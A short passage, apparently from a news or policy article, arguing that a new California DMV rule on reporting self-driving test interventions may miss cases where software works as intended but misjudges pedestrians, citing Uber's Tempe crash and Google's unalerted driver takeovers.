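But the new rule may also leave out the interventions that matter most. Software can work as its developers intended and still misjudge a pedestrian, and it is unclear whether the DMV would call that a malfunction. Uber's software at Tempe, for example, worked as intended but was poorly designed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If a test driver in California braked in time in a similar situation, the company might conclude that it had nothing to report. Google's takeovers without an alert, some of which prevented collisions according to simulations, became public only because the old rule covered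 them.
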